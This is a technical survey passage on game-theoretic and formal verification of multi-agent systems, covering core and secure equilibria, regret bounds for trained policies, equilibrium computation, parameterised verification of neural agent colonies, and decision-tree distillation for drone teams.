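A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one agent acting alone. The replica control protocol shows why this can be too weak. Suppose five agents queue for the data item, each request needs three yes votes from the other agents, and the last agent in the queue gets access automatically. If everyone always votes no, only the last agent gets access. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can get its own request approved by changing its votes on other agents' requests.

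Gutierrez and colleagues list several properties for this protocol, including that every agent gets access infinitely often in every equilibrium. They report only running times, not whether this property holds, but their description of the rules seems to make it false. The first four agents could agree to approve only each other's requests, in turn. Each request would then have three votes whatever the fifth agent does, and the fifth might never get access.

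The *core* takes such agreements into account. It contains the combinations of strategies from which no group of agents could gain by deviating together. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) extends rational verification to the core. Whether a group gains depends on how the remaining agents react, so the paper gives two definitions. The first counts a deviation only if the group gains however the remaining agents react. The second considers only *credible* reactions, those that leave the remaining agents no worse off than before the deviation.

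The difference can decide whether a standoff is stable. Suppose A wants to get across, B only wants to avoid a collision, and both wait forever. Under the worst-case definition, this standoff is in the core. A cannot guarantee a crossing because B might go at the same moment, and B would gain nothing from a joint deviation because it already has what it wants. But a crash would violate B's own goal, so that reaction is not credible. Under the other definition, A gains by going, so the standoff is not in the core. It isn't a Nash equilibrium either, since A would get across if B kept waiting, so the worst-case core can include outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

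Both definitions require a way to make agreements binding, which Gutierrez and colleagues leave outside the model. Cars from the same fleet can make binding agreements through their software, but cars from rival manufacturers would need a shared protocol or a traffic law. The checks range in difficulty from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME, which is one exponential above the Nash problem.

Groups may also deviate to cause harm. Brice studies *strong secure equilibria*, in which no coalition can harm another player without harming at least one of its own members, and recommends them as a model for protocols between parties that do not trust each other. When each car's goal is to go first, the equilibrium "A goes, B waits" fails this test because B has already lost and can crash into A without making its own outcome worse. The collision passes because both cars have lost and neither can be made worse off.

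### Which equilibrium will the agents reach?

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, but the definition does not specify how the agents come to choose those strategies. This limits E-Nash, because the cars may settle on an unsafe equilibrium even when a safe one exists.

A positive answer to A-Nash covers every equilibrium, but it guarantees correct behavior only if the agents all choose the same one. At the crossing where each car just wants to get across, every deterministic equilibrium is safe, but the cars still collide if each plays its part in the equilibrium where it goes first, because that combination isn't an equilibrium. Zero-sum games do not have this problem, because any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other.

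One could choose the equilibrium that is best for the group. In their work on complexity, Gutierrez and colleagues also study outcomes that maximise the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. In the one-shot crossing, both deterministic equilibria have a total payoff of 3 and a minimum of 1, so they tie on both criteria. Something outside the payoffs has to break the tie, such as a traffic light, a rule of the road or identifiers assigned to the cars.

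If the agents' strategies already exist, one can also check whether they form an equilibrium, instead of asking about all equilibria. Brice and colleagues prove that this check can be done in polynomial time for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria when the strategies have finite memory and the agents have parity goals. A trained network that takes real-valued observations would first need a finite description.

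## Do equilibrium guarantees apply to agents that were trained?

A proof that every equilibrium is safe covers two trained cars only if their policies form an equilibrium, and training does not ensure that they do. Each car usually learns while the other is still changing, and training stops when the allotted time or compute runs out. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* notes that methods that update several agents' neural networks at the same time have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

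Work on equilibria involves three separate tasks:

- Computing an equilibrium produces strategies that someone could install in the agents.
- Proving a property of every equilibrium, as EVE does, gives a guarantee for any agents that are in one.
- Checking given policies shows how far those particular policies are from an equilibrium.

Checking given policies can be much easier than proving something about all equilibria. For discounted rewards, the question about all equilibria may be undecidable, but Brice and colleagues can check in polynomial time whether given finite-memory strategies in a turn-based game form an equilibrium. Their *deviation game* follows two plays in parallel, one in which everyone keeps to the given strategies and one in which a single player deviates. The strategies are an equilibrium if no player can do better by deviating.

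### How much could one agent gain?

An agent's *regret* is the most it could gain by changing only its own policy. To compute it:

1. Freeze the policies of all the other agents, which then act as part of the environment.
2. Find the policy that earns the remaining agent the most in that environment, called its *best response*.
3. Subtract what the agent's actual policy earns.

Step 2 involves only one player, so if the model is finite, value iteration solves it by picking the best action in each state, without solving any matrix games.

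Take the one-shot crossing with payoffs, and suppose that training has left each car going with probability 0.1. Each then earns

0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.17.

Against such a partner, always going earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, and always waiting earns 0.1. The best response is to go, so each car's regret is 0.8 − 0.17 = 0.63.

| A goes with probability | B goes with probability | Each car's regret | Chance of a collision |
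|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1% |
| 2/13 | 2/13 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 100% |

The cars in the first row are far from equilibrium, yet they collide less than half as often as the cars in the randomised equilibrium, so safety and equilibrium need to be checked separately.

Regret still matters for safety if somebody can change the policies later. The owner of either car in the first row has a reason to retrain it to go more often. If A switches to always going and B stays as it is, the chance of a collision rises from 1% to 10%.

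### What a small regret implies

Policies form an *ε-equilibrium* if no agent's regret exceeds ε. A proof about exact equilibria may not apply to such policies, however small ε is. Suppose a car gets a payoff of 1.001 for stopping for a pedestrian and 1 for driving on. The car stops in every equilibrium, but never stopping gives it a regret of only 0.001. *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) notes more generally that a small regret describes payoffs and does not show that the policies resemble any particular equilibrium.

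The proof therefore has to cover every ε-equilibrium. At the crossing, if B goes with probability b, A earns 13b − 2 more by waiting than by going. If A goes with probability a, its regret is at least a(13b − 2). When both regrets are at most 0.05, the chance of a collision is at most 3.1%, which the cars reach if each goes with probability 0.176. For exact equilibria, the maximum is 2.4%.

Papers combine the agents' regrets in different ways, so published figures need careful reading. *Exploitability* can mean the largest regret of any agent, but *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average regret. With ten agents and an average of 0.05, one agent's regret could be as high as 0.5.

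Errors in the payoffs also add to the regret. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) studies an attacker-defender matrix game with estimated payoffs, and bounds the true regret by the solver's error plus a term for the estimation error. If every payoff is within 0.1 of its true value, that term is at most 0.2, because regret is a difference between two payoffs. The bound covers only deviations to strategies in the matrix.

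### Why a learned best response is not enough

With neural policies and a large state space, nobody can list all the deviations. The usual substitute is an *exploiter*, a new agent trained against the frozen policies. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact best responses in small games such as Kuhn poker and trains an exploiter when the game tree is too large.

A learned best response, or exploiter, gives only a lower bound on regret, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. If the exploiter gains 0.3, the regret is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. If it gains nothing, its training may have missed a profitable deviation.

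One way to test an exploiter is to run it against a known equilibrium, where the correct regret is 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports slightly negative values, meaning the exploiter did a little worse than the strategy it should have matched, and treats their closeness to 0 as evidence that the method works. In some games this test is too easy. For example, if car B goes with probability 2/13, car A earns 2/13 whatever it does, so an exploiter that had learned nothing would also measure a regret of 0. Policies with a known weakness would make a harder test.

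The results in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* include a case where the search for profitable deviations almost certainly missed one. A guard tries to catch an intruder on a slippery grid, and the intruder tries to escape. According to a numerical solution of this game, the guard can catch the intruder with probability about 0.13 whatever the intruder does. But the trained intruder escaped in at least 99.9% of 5,000 test episodes. The guard could therefore gain about 0.13 by changing its policy, if it may use any strategy, yet the reported regret for the two agents together is 0.000. The search froze the intruder's policy and continued training the guard with the same learning algorithm, which evidently failed to find a better policy. The paper warns that such a search cannot certify an ε-equilibrium.

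### Bounding regret from above

One simple upper bound comes from letting the deviating agent see the whole state, since extra information can only help it against frozen policies.

For ReLU policies, a deterministic environment and a fixed horizon, the mixed-integer encoding of Hosseini and colleagues could in principle compute exactly the most an agent can gain by deviating. One program would contain two runs from the same starting state, much like a deviation game. All agents follow their networks in the first run, while in the second one agent chooses its actions freely and the others still follow their networks. The solver maximises the free agent's reward in the second run minus its reward in the first, and this reward must also be piecewise-linear. With two agents, each step needs three network copies instead of the two needed for a single run. Even if the solver runs out of time,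 its current upper bound is valid, apart from rounding.

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, obtain an upper bound for finite games with unknown transition probabilities. Their method searches for an ε-equilibrium in which the agents have a high average probability of meeting their goals:

1. Train joint policies cooperatively for different sets of agents whose goals should be met, and rank them by that average.
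2. Estimate the game's transition probabilities by trying every action many times in every state the search discovers.
3. For each agent, solve the zero-sum game in which all the others punish it as soon as it deviates.
4. Accept the first joint policy from which no agent could gain more than ε, after allowing for the estimation error.

In their example, four cars meet at an intersection. The blue, green and orange cars all want to cross before the black one, and the black car wants to cross before green and orange. Blue also wants to stay a car's length ahead of green and orange. The policy in which only black misses its goal fails the check, because black can slip into the gap behind blue. The algorithm eventually finds an equilibrium in which black and blue meet their goals.

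Any policy the method returns is an ε-equilibrium with a probability that the user chooses. But the guarantee covers the trained policies together with the punishments, so every car must notice a deviation and switch to the right punishment. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited. The bound on the number of samples grows with the cube of the number of states and the fourth power of the horizon.

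### Training towards an equilibrium

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent a temporal-logic goal and a target probability of meeting it. An automaton tracks each episode, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if it has met its goal. Without discounting, the agent's expected reward then equals its probability of success.

After training, the policies stay fixed and run through n new episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true success rate lies within

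√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one. For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043. The certificate is valid for any fixed policies, whether or not they are near an equilibrium. In five of the eight games tested, the results were:

| Game | Required probability | Observed | Total regret found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, three players | 0.8 | 0.969 | 0.002 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
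| Collecting coins | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.044 |
| Claiming territory | 0.25 | 0.923 | 0.031 |
| Harvesting apples | 0.8 | 0.817 | 0.206 |

Each row describes the agent with the highest success rate in that game, averaged over five training runs, so the other agents may have done much worse. The harvest result is inconclusive, because the interval starts at 0.774, and the search found considerable gains from deviating.

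Sometimes no equilibrium can meet the requirement. In the game with the guard and a single intruder, the guard should succeed with probability 0.3. The intruder can hold that probability to 0.13, so in any 0.05-equilibrium the guard succeeds with probability at most 0.18, and more training will not help. This bound applies to trained policies if neither agent's regret exceeds 0.05.

Nash-Q is the only one of the learning methods with a proof of convergence, and the proof requires extra conditions. Nash-Q keeps a table of values and solves a small game in each state. It finished only on the stag hunt, a repeated game with two actions per player, and timed out after 96 hours on the other games.

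Training agents to imitate experts who are already in equilibrium does not avoid the problem. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that a fast method for computing exactly the smallest possible regret for a given imitation error would also give a fast method for finding equilibria in two-player matrix games. Most researchers believe no such method exists. Experts who never deviate also give the agents no examples of how to respond to a deviation.

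Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, object that training for an equilibrium ignores irrational opponents. They use Strategy Logic to describe what a team should achieve against other strategies, and train a response to each one. In their example, a ship must sail around a pirate, and neither can see the other. Some route works against each pirate strategy, but no single route works against all of them.

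The training target is weaker than the formula because it draws the opponent's strategy at random and maximises the probability of success. A ship that escapes nine out of ten equally likely pirates scores 0.9, even though the claim that it escapes every pirate is false. The logic guides the training here but does not yield a proof about the resulting policy.

### Computing an equilibrium instead

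If a model of the game is available, one can compute equilibrium strategies and use them in place of trained ones. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) compute such strategies for agents with neural perception over a fixed horizon. They unfold the game into a tree from one starting state and run the perception networks at each node to find out what the agents perceive. No solver has to encode the networks as constraints, so they can be of any kind. However, the result covers only that starting state, whereas the coalition check of Akintunde and colleagues covers a range. The strategies may also use the full state.

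The computation also needs a criterion for choosing among equilibria. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) compares two criteria for three cars at an intersection. Maximising the total payoff, or *social welfare*, makes the second car yield and gives payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. Minimising the difference between payoffs leads to a Nash equilibrium with a 0.2% chance of a crash, in which every car gets between −9.3 and −9.9, close to the −10 each would get if they all waited. With a shared coin toss, every car gets 0 on average and there are no crashes.

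Yan and colleagues maximise welfare, the agents' total payoff. The standard method, *backward induction*, works from the last stage to the first, choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each point. This produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but its welfare can be arbitrarily low.

In their example, player 1 can steer the game to a second stage whose equilibria include payoffs of (0, 8) and (5, 2). Backward induction selects (0, 8) because it has the higher total. Player 1 would then get nothing from the second stage, so it takes another route that gives payoffs of (1, −100). If backward induction had selected (5, 2), player 1 would have chosen the second stage, and the total would have been 7 instead of −99. The example still works if −100 is replaced with any lower number.

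To avoid this, all stages have to be solved together. For the one-shot crossing, let a and b be the cars' probabilities of going and V the expected payoff of A. The constraints for A are

- V = −10ab + 2a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b
- V ≥ 2 − 12b, so always going is no better
- V ≥ b, so always waiting is no better.

B has three similar constraints. The solutions are exactly the three equilibria, and maximising the sum of the two expected payoffs selects one with the highest welfare. In a longer game, every point in the tree has its own constraints, and the expected payoffs at later points replace the fixed numbers. The program is nonlinear because it multiplies variables such as a and b.

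It also grows quickly. With two actions per car and a new state after every joint action, five steps give 341 decision points and 2,046 variables. *Frozen subgame improvement* therefore solves a small part at a time:

1. Find any subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction.
2. Pick one path through the tree.
3. Freeze the strategies and expected payoffs everywhere else, and solve the nonlinear program for the points on that path.
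4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

Every round ends with a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose welfare is at least as high as before. In the example above, picking the path through the second stage leads to the total of 7. The method is not guaranteed to reach the best equilibrium, because some improvements may require changes on several paths at once.

The first test has two vehicles and two parking spaces on a 5 × 4 grid. Each vehicle loses 1 per move, and the second can earn a bonus of 5.5 by visiting a certain cell early. The percepts give the exact positions, so this test involves no real network. With the bonus, frozen subgame improvement raised the welfare of the Nash equilibrium from −5 to −4.5. For correlated equilibria, backward induction and frozen subgame improvement both reached a welfare of −1.5 with a horizon of eight steps. With six steps, the backward induction plan had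 the second vehicle collect the bonus, which left it too little time to park and gave a welfare of −2.5. The improved plan parked both vehicles.

These models had only 258 and 386 states. Backward induction took 0.6 to 4.9 seconds, and the improvement step 0.2 to 3.8 seconds. Yan and colleagues say that backward induction is generally much faster for correlated equilibria than for Nash equilibria, but here it took about 3.5 times as long for correlated equilibria.

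The second test uses the two aircraft and their advisory networks. When the aim was to maximise the altitude difference at a given moment, the equilibrium strategies reached a safe separation sooner than the zero-sum ones. This is expected if both pilots share the aim, because the best joint plan is then an equilibrium.

A further version also rewards the pilots for saving fuel and for keeping their trust in the advisories, which changes at random. With the largest amount of randomness, the results for backward induction were:

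| Seconds until the horizontal paths converge | States | Building the model | Nash | Correlated | Altitude difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.07 s | 82 feet |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 123 feet |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 26.7 s | 5.8 s | 199 feet |

Building the model soon took far longer than solving it, and the number of states grew more than tenfold with each extra second. Yan and colleagues set the safety limit at 200 feet for this version, and none of these equilibria reaches it. In the four-second case, the pilots also disregarded the advisories 20% of the time. Yan and colleagues describe a similar equilibrium in which the ownship's pilot ignores an advisory and so burns less fuel.

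## Can a result hold for any number of agents?

Every method so far requires a known number of agents, but traffic has no fixed number of cars, and a proof for three agents may not hold for four. For example, if three cars reach a crossroads from different directions and each must give way to the car on its right, one has nobody on its right and can go first. With a fourth car in the remaining direction, every car has another on its right, so all four wait forever.

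Checking larger and larger systems one by one soon becomes impractical. If each agent has ten local states, n agents have 10ⁿ joint states. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) reports that model checkers of the time could handle about 10¹⁵ states and beyond, which in this example means about fifteen agents. Even if every system up to that size passed, a system of sixteen agents could still fail.

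### One template, any number of copies

*Parameterised verification* means checking whether a specification holds for every number of agents. The model consists of an environment and an *agent template*, which can be copied any number of times to create identical agents. The specification uses variables to refer to agents. For example, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) considers the requirement that two agents are never in a restricted area together. This must hold for every pair of agents in every system with at least two.

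Kouvaros notes that the problem is undecidable in general, so a method must either restrict the systems and specifications it accepts or sometimes give no answer. Many methods look for a *cutoff*, a number of agents beyond which no larger system needs checking. When no cutoff exists, the system often has cycles that it can repeat only a certain number of times, depending on exactly how many agents it has.

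Identical agents make the problem easier in two ways. First, they are interchangeable. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but a proof about agents 1 and 2 covers every pair, because swapping the names of two agents turns any possible path into another possible path.

Second, it may be enough to know which local states are occupied, not which agents occupy them or how many do. Ten agents with five local states each have almost 10 million joint states, but only 31 non-empty sets of occupied states. Adding more agents doesn't change the number of sets.

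### The model for neural agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* applies this idea to neural interpreted systems, in which a network handles perception and a hand-written protocol lists the permitted actions. The model has the following conditions:

- All agents are copies of one template and start in the same local state.
- An agent's next private state depends on its own local state and action, the environment's action, and the *set* of actions that the agents have just performed.
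- Its percept depends only on its own local state and the state of the environment.
- The environment also responds only to the set of actions.

An agent can therefore find out that somebody performed an action, but not who did or how many.

The number of agents matters in this model only because the protocol allows more than one action in some local states. If it allowed only one action in each, the copies would always act alike, as two cars with the same network do, and a hundred agents would behave exactly like one.

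The paper's example is a *guarding game*, in which a colony of agents needs at least one guard at every step. Each agent has between 0 and 4 health points and starts with 3. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if somebody guards and loses 3 if nobody does. An agent with no points left is permanently dead. The network takes the agent's health as input and determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, while the others must rest.

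Suppose the network volunteers at 3 or 4 points, which fits the reported results. The first two steps then look like this for a colony of any size:

| Health levels now | Choices | Health levels next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All guard | 1 |
| 3 | Some guard, some rest | 1 and 4 |
| 3 | All rest | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | All those at 4 guard | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | Some of those at 4 guard | 2 and 4 |
| 1 and 4 | Nobody guards | 0 and 1 |

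A thousand agents have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions at the first step, but these lead to only three sets of health levels.

### From any number to a bounded number

We cannot tell from the sets alone whether agents 1 and 2 are alive. If the occupied levels are 0 and 4, either agent could be dead. The method therefore models each of the *m* agents mentioned in the specification as an ordinary agent, and represents all the others by a single *zero-one agent*. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of those other agents occupies. At each step, it picks a non-empty set of permitted actions for every occupied state, since agents in the same state may choose different actions.

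This gives an *abstract system* with m + 1 agents and the environment. One system *simulates* another if it can match the other's behaviour step by step, as far as the specification can tell. Three theorems connect the abstract system to the real ones:

1. The abstract system simulates every real system with at least m + 1 agents.
2. For any fixed number of steps, some real system simulates the abstract one.
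3. Every real system simulates all smaller ones that have at least m agents.

The third holds because an extra agent can copy agent 1. The extra agent is then always in the same state as agent 1 and takes the same action, so the set of actions does not change.

For the second, the real system needs enough agents to occupy every state in the zero-one agent's set. With two actions, a group of agents in the same state may have to split in two at each step. A group of 2ᵏ agents can do this k times, so 2ᵏ agents besides the m named ones are always enough. For two named agents and five steps, that makes 34 agents, compared with three in the abstract system.

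The specifications are temporal formulas with a fixed horizon. Each formula begins with its quantifiers over agents, then requires a property to hold either on all paths or on at least one path, without mixing the two.

- A requirement about all paths holds for every number of agents exactly when the abstract system satisfies it. If it fails for some number, it also fails for every larger number.
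- A claim that some path exists holds for every number exactly when it holds for the smallest system, the one with m agents. If it fails there, it may still become true as agents join, and then it stays true.

The paper prescribes a few more checks than this, but the third theorem makes them unnecessary. The paper uses the term *emergence threshold* for a number of agents such that a property always holds with that many or more. In this model, a requirement about all paths can't start to hold as agents are added, because adding agents only adds behaviour.

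### What the case study checked

The network for the guarding game has two hidden layers of four ReLUs. Four agents shared it during training. VenMAS, the tool that also produced the two-aircraft results, ran each verification check on an ordinary PC with a one-hour limit.

The first question was whether there is a path on which two given agents are both alive after k steps. The times in seconds were:

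| Agents | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.46 | 5.49 | 61.47 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 133.28 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 3.41 | 17.74 | 95.83 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 17.58 | Timeout | Timeout |

Two agents can both survive two steps but not three. Three agents can survive at every horizon tested, so the threshold is three agents for horizons of three to five steps.

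When one of two agents guards and the other rests, their combined health falls by one point. The best they can do is go from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then (2, 2), where neither volunteers and both die. Three agents can survive by taking turns guarding. Their health goes from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3) and back to (2, 2, 4), and this three-state cycle can repeat forever. Three agents are therefore enough at any horizon, including those the tool did not reach.

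Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, say that verification times grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their table only partly supports this, since at five steps the check for four agents was about thirty times faster than the check for three. Finding a path can be quick even in a large system if many paths would suffice.

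The second question was whether two or three given agents are alive after k steps on *every* path, in a colony of any size. The answer is no after one step, because all the agents might rest. It is also no for any larger k, because dead agents stay dead. The tool still ran out of time at three steps and at six. For three given agents, the check at five steps took 2,197 seconds.

The case study is a weak test of the neural part. The network's only input is a health level with five possible values, so a table with five entries could replace it. The theorems also cover agents with real-valued states, but the case study does not show how long checking them would take.

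### Temporal or strategic?

These specifications are temporal, so they cover coalition formulas only when the coalition contains every agent or none. They cannot express that a few agents can keep themselves alive whatever the others do.

In this game, three agents that take turns guarding can ensure that a colony of any size always has a guard, whatever the other agents do. This argument has to be made by hand, because the logic has no coalition operator. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* leaves strategic properties to future work.

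*Parameterised Model Checking for Alternating-time Temporal Logic* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) defines a version of ATL for any number of agents without neural networks. It could express, for instance, that a small group can force a whole swarm to change direction. Each agent has finitely many states, sees only its own state and has no memory. An agent that saw the whole state could tell how many agents there are, and this alone would make the model checking problem undecidable. The problem is undecidable in general even when agents see only their own state, but the paper gives a sound and complete method for a special class of systems.

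*Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet, 2026) studies a player who must reach a goal against an unknown number of opponents and can learn about that number during the game. For example, one road might be safe for car A if there are at most two other cars, and another if there are at least three. At first, A can't tell which road is safe. If it first passes a sign that shows which case holds, it can pick the right one.

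The algorithm tracks which numbers of opponents are still possible. A player who can win without knowing whether there are two, three or four opponents can also win knowing that there are two or three, so the algorithm stores only the largest sets of numbers with which the player can win. Deciding whether the player can win is PSPACE-complete. The tests had up to 126 positions, with 2,048 to 32,768 possible sets at each, and again used no neural networks.

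### When agents count, or differ

The single-lane crossing does not fit the neural model once there are three cars. If one car goes and two wait, the set of actions is {Go, Wait}. If two go and one waits, the set is the same, but the two moving cars crash. The copying argument also fails here, because a copy of the car that goes would hit the original.

In the 2016 model of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, an agent reacts to the set of actions that the *other* agents perform. The model can represent the crossing because a car that goes can tell whether another car went at the same moment. However, their undecidability proof, which concerns specifications without a horizon, relies on an agent's ability to detect that it is the only one performing an action. For a fixed horizon, an abstraction of the crossing would at least have to distinguish one car from several.

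Agents with identifiers are not interchangeable, so a proof about cars 1 and 2 does not cover cars 7 and 8. Bertrand and colleagues note that when agents have identities, it is often undecidable whether even a simple property holds for every number of agents.

A limited number of roles is easier to handle. For agents without neural networks, Kouvaros describes extensions that allow several templates. The neural model has only one template, but its protocol could let each agent choose a role at the first step and store it in its private state. The proof would then have to cover every division of roles, including one in which all the agents choose to be the leader.

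### Certificates that depend only on neighbours

Another way to cover large systems is to prove a property of each agent and its neighbours. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does this for collisions, using simplified copies of trained policies. It checks pairs of agents and adds up their collision probabilities.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train two further networks alongside each controller. One computes a *barrier function*, which is 0 or more only in safe states, and the controller must keep it from falling below 0. The other computes a *Lyapunov function*, which measures how far the agent is from its goal and must shrink over time. The conditions for each agent involve only a limited number of its nearest neighbours. They can therefore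 train and verify a small system and reuse the result in a larger one whose parts have the same structure. They tested this on groups of robots and lines of vehicles.

Progress is harder to transfer than safety because the agents' influences on one another add up. Suppose each agent's distance V from its goal would shrink at rate V if it were alone, but each other agent can increase that distance at a rate of 0.4 times its own distance from its goal. If all the distances are equal, three agents still approach their goals, since each distance changes at a rate of at most −V + 0.8V, which is negative. With four agents, this bound becomes −V + 1.2V, which is positive, so progress is no longer guaranteed. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues excludes such cases with a condition on the combined influences of all the agents. For safety, their condition applies to each pair of agents separately, so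 a new agent cannot invalidate it for the others.

*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that a valid barrier function of this local kind keeps a swarm of any size safe if the swarm starts in the set the function certifies. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) shows how to build certificates for some large systems from those of smaller ones without further verification. Both results require a valid certificate to start with, which training a network does not by itself guarantee.

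## What can be checked when the agents are too large for exact proof?

Hosseini and colleagues checked recurrent policies exactly, but each had at most 64 neurons. Many trained policies have more than a thousand, and language models are far larger. For such agents, one can prove properties of a simpler copy, search for failures, or use a filter to block unsafe actions while the agents run.

### Replacing the networks with decision trees

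A decision tree chooses an action by working through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells. Model checkers can handle such rules directly. Farooq and Iqbal, in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, train trees to imitate the networks of a drone team and then verify the trees. The drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within 8 cells. The method has four steps:

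1. Describe each situation by 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages just received.
2. Run the networks for 1,000 episodes, record 100,000 decisions, and train a tree for each drone to predict them.
3. Translate the trees into a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. The chain usually takes the tree's action. It sometimes takes a random one instead, more often where the tree predicts the network poorly.
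4. Compute the probability of each required property with the model checker PRISM.

For five drones, the tree and the network agreed on 97.9% of new decisions, a measure called *fidelity*. Trees that used only the raw observations reached 78.2%. When policies exchanged lists of real numbers instead of messages from a fixed set, fidelity was about 85% and verification took around three hours instead of 52 minutes.

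A chain for the whole team would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal calculate the collision probability for each pair of drones and add these up. If each pair's probability is correct, the sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one pair collides. But each drone also reacts to drones outside its pair. The calculation represents those drones with a statistical model estimated from another 1,000 episodes, so the pair probabilities are also estimates.

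The trees met 16 of the 18 requirements. The table shows six of them for five drones, with simulation results for the original networks where Farooq and Iqbal report them.

| Property | Required | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
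| The team always stays connected by radio | At least 90% | 94.3% | Not reported |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The result for staying connected cannot be right for the set-up Farooq and Iqbal describe. The drones start at random positions, and any two start within 8 cells of each other with a probability of about 34%. Five drones form ten pairs, so they start with 3.4 links on average. Connecting five drones takes at least four links. If 94.3% of the starts had four or more links, the average would be at least 3.77. Either the drones start closer together than the paper states, or its formula measures something else.

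Their error estimate for collisions also has a problem. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and conclude that the total stays well below the 1% limit. But adding 1.68 points to their collision estimate of 0.41% for seven drones means the total could be about 2.1%.

### What carries over to the networks?

Each drone makes up to 200 decisions per episode. At 97.9% fidelity, a tree would agree with its network throughout a full-length episode only 1.4% of the time if the disagreements were independent, and one different move can change the rest of the episode.

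Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case bound is the tree's failure probability plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate. For collisions, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, which they call vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. To bring the bound below 1%, the fidelity (one minus the disagreement rate) would have to be about 99.997%.

Agents too large for exact proof can be tested in simulation instead. The networks' collision rate over 10,000 simulated episodes was close to that of the trees. The estimated rates of capturing all the targets differed more, by 4.4 percentage points. This may be because 68% of the disagreements between the networks and the trees occurred where a drone had at least three others in radio range, and only 7% where two drones were within two cells of each other.

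The simulation alone supports the claim about collisions, because about 20 collisions in 10,000 random episodes make a true rate above 1% very unlikely. The trees add a model that people can read and query. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using the same trees to verify the team for other starting positions, but they measured neither the fidelity nor the match with simulation for those positions. If the drones were flown with the trees instead of the networks, disagreements between the two would no longer matter, but the estimated model of the other drones would still need checking.

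### Searching for failures

A search runs the original networks, so it doesn't need a simpler copy of them. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested teams whose networks have three hidden layers of 512 neurons. They define a *coordination failure* as a failure caused by incompatible choices even though each agent picks the action it estimates to be best, such as when two G cars crash.

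Each network estimates how much reward will follow each available action. The agents share one reward, so their estimates for their best actions should roughly match, and Gross and colleagues treat a large difference as a warning sign. Their method, DisQ, works as follows:

1. Run 25 episodes and record how far the agents' highest estimates differ at the start. Set a threshold that about 90% of starts stay below.
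2. Propose a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and varies the starts that led to the lowest rewards.
3. Compute the agents' estimates for that state. If the difference is below the threshold, discard the state without running an episode.
4. Otherwise, run the episode and count it as a failure if the total reward is low enough.

"Low enough" means no higher than the reward in the worst 5% of random episodes.

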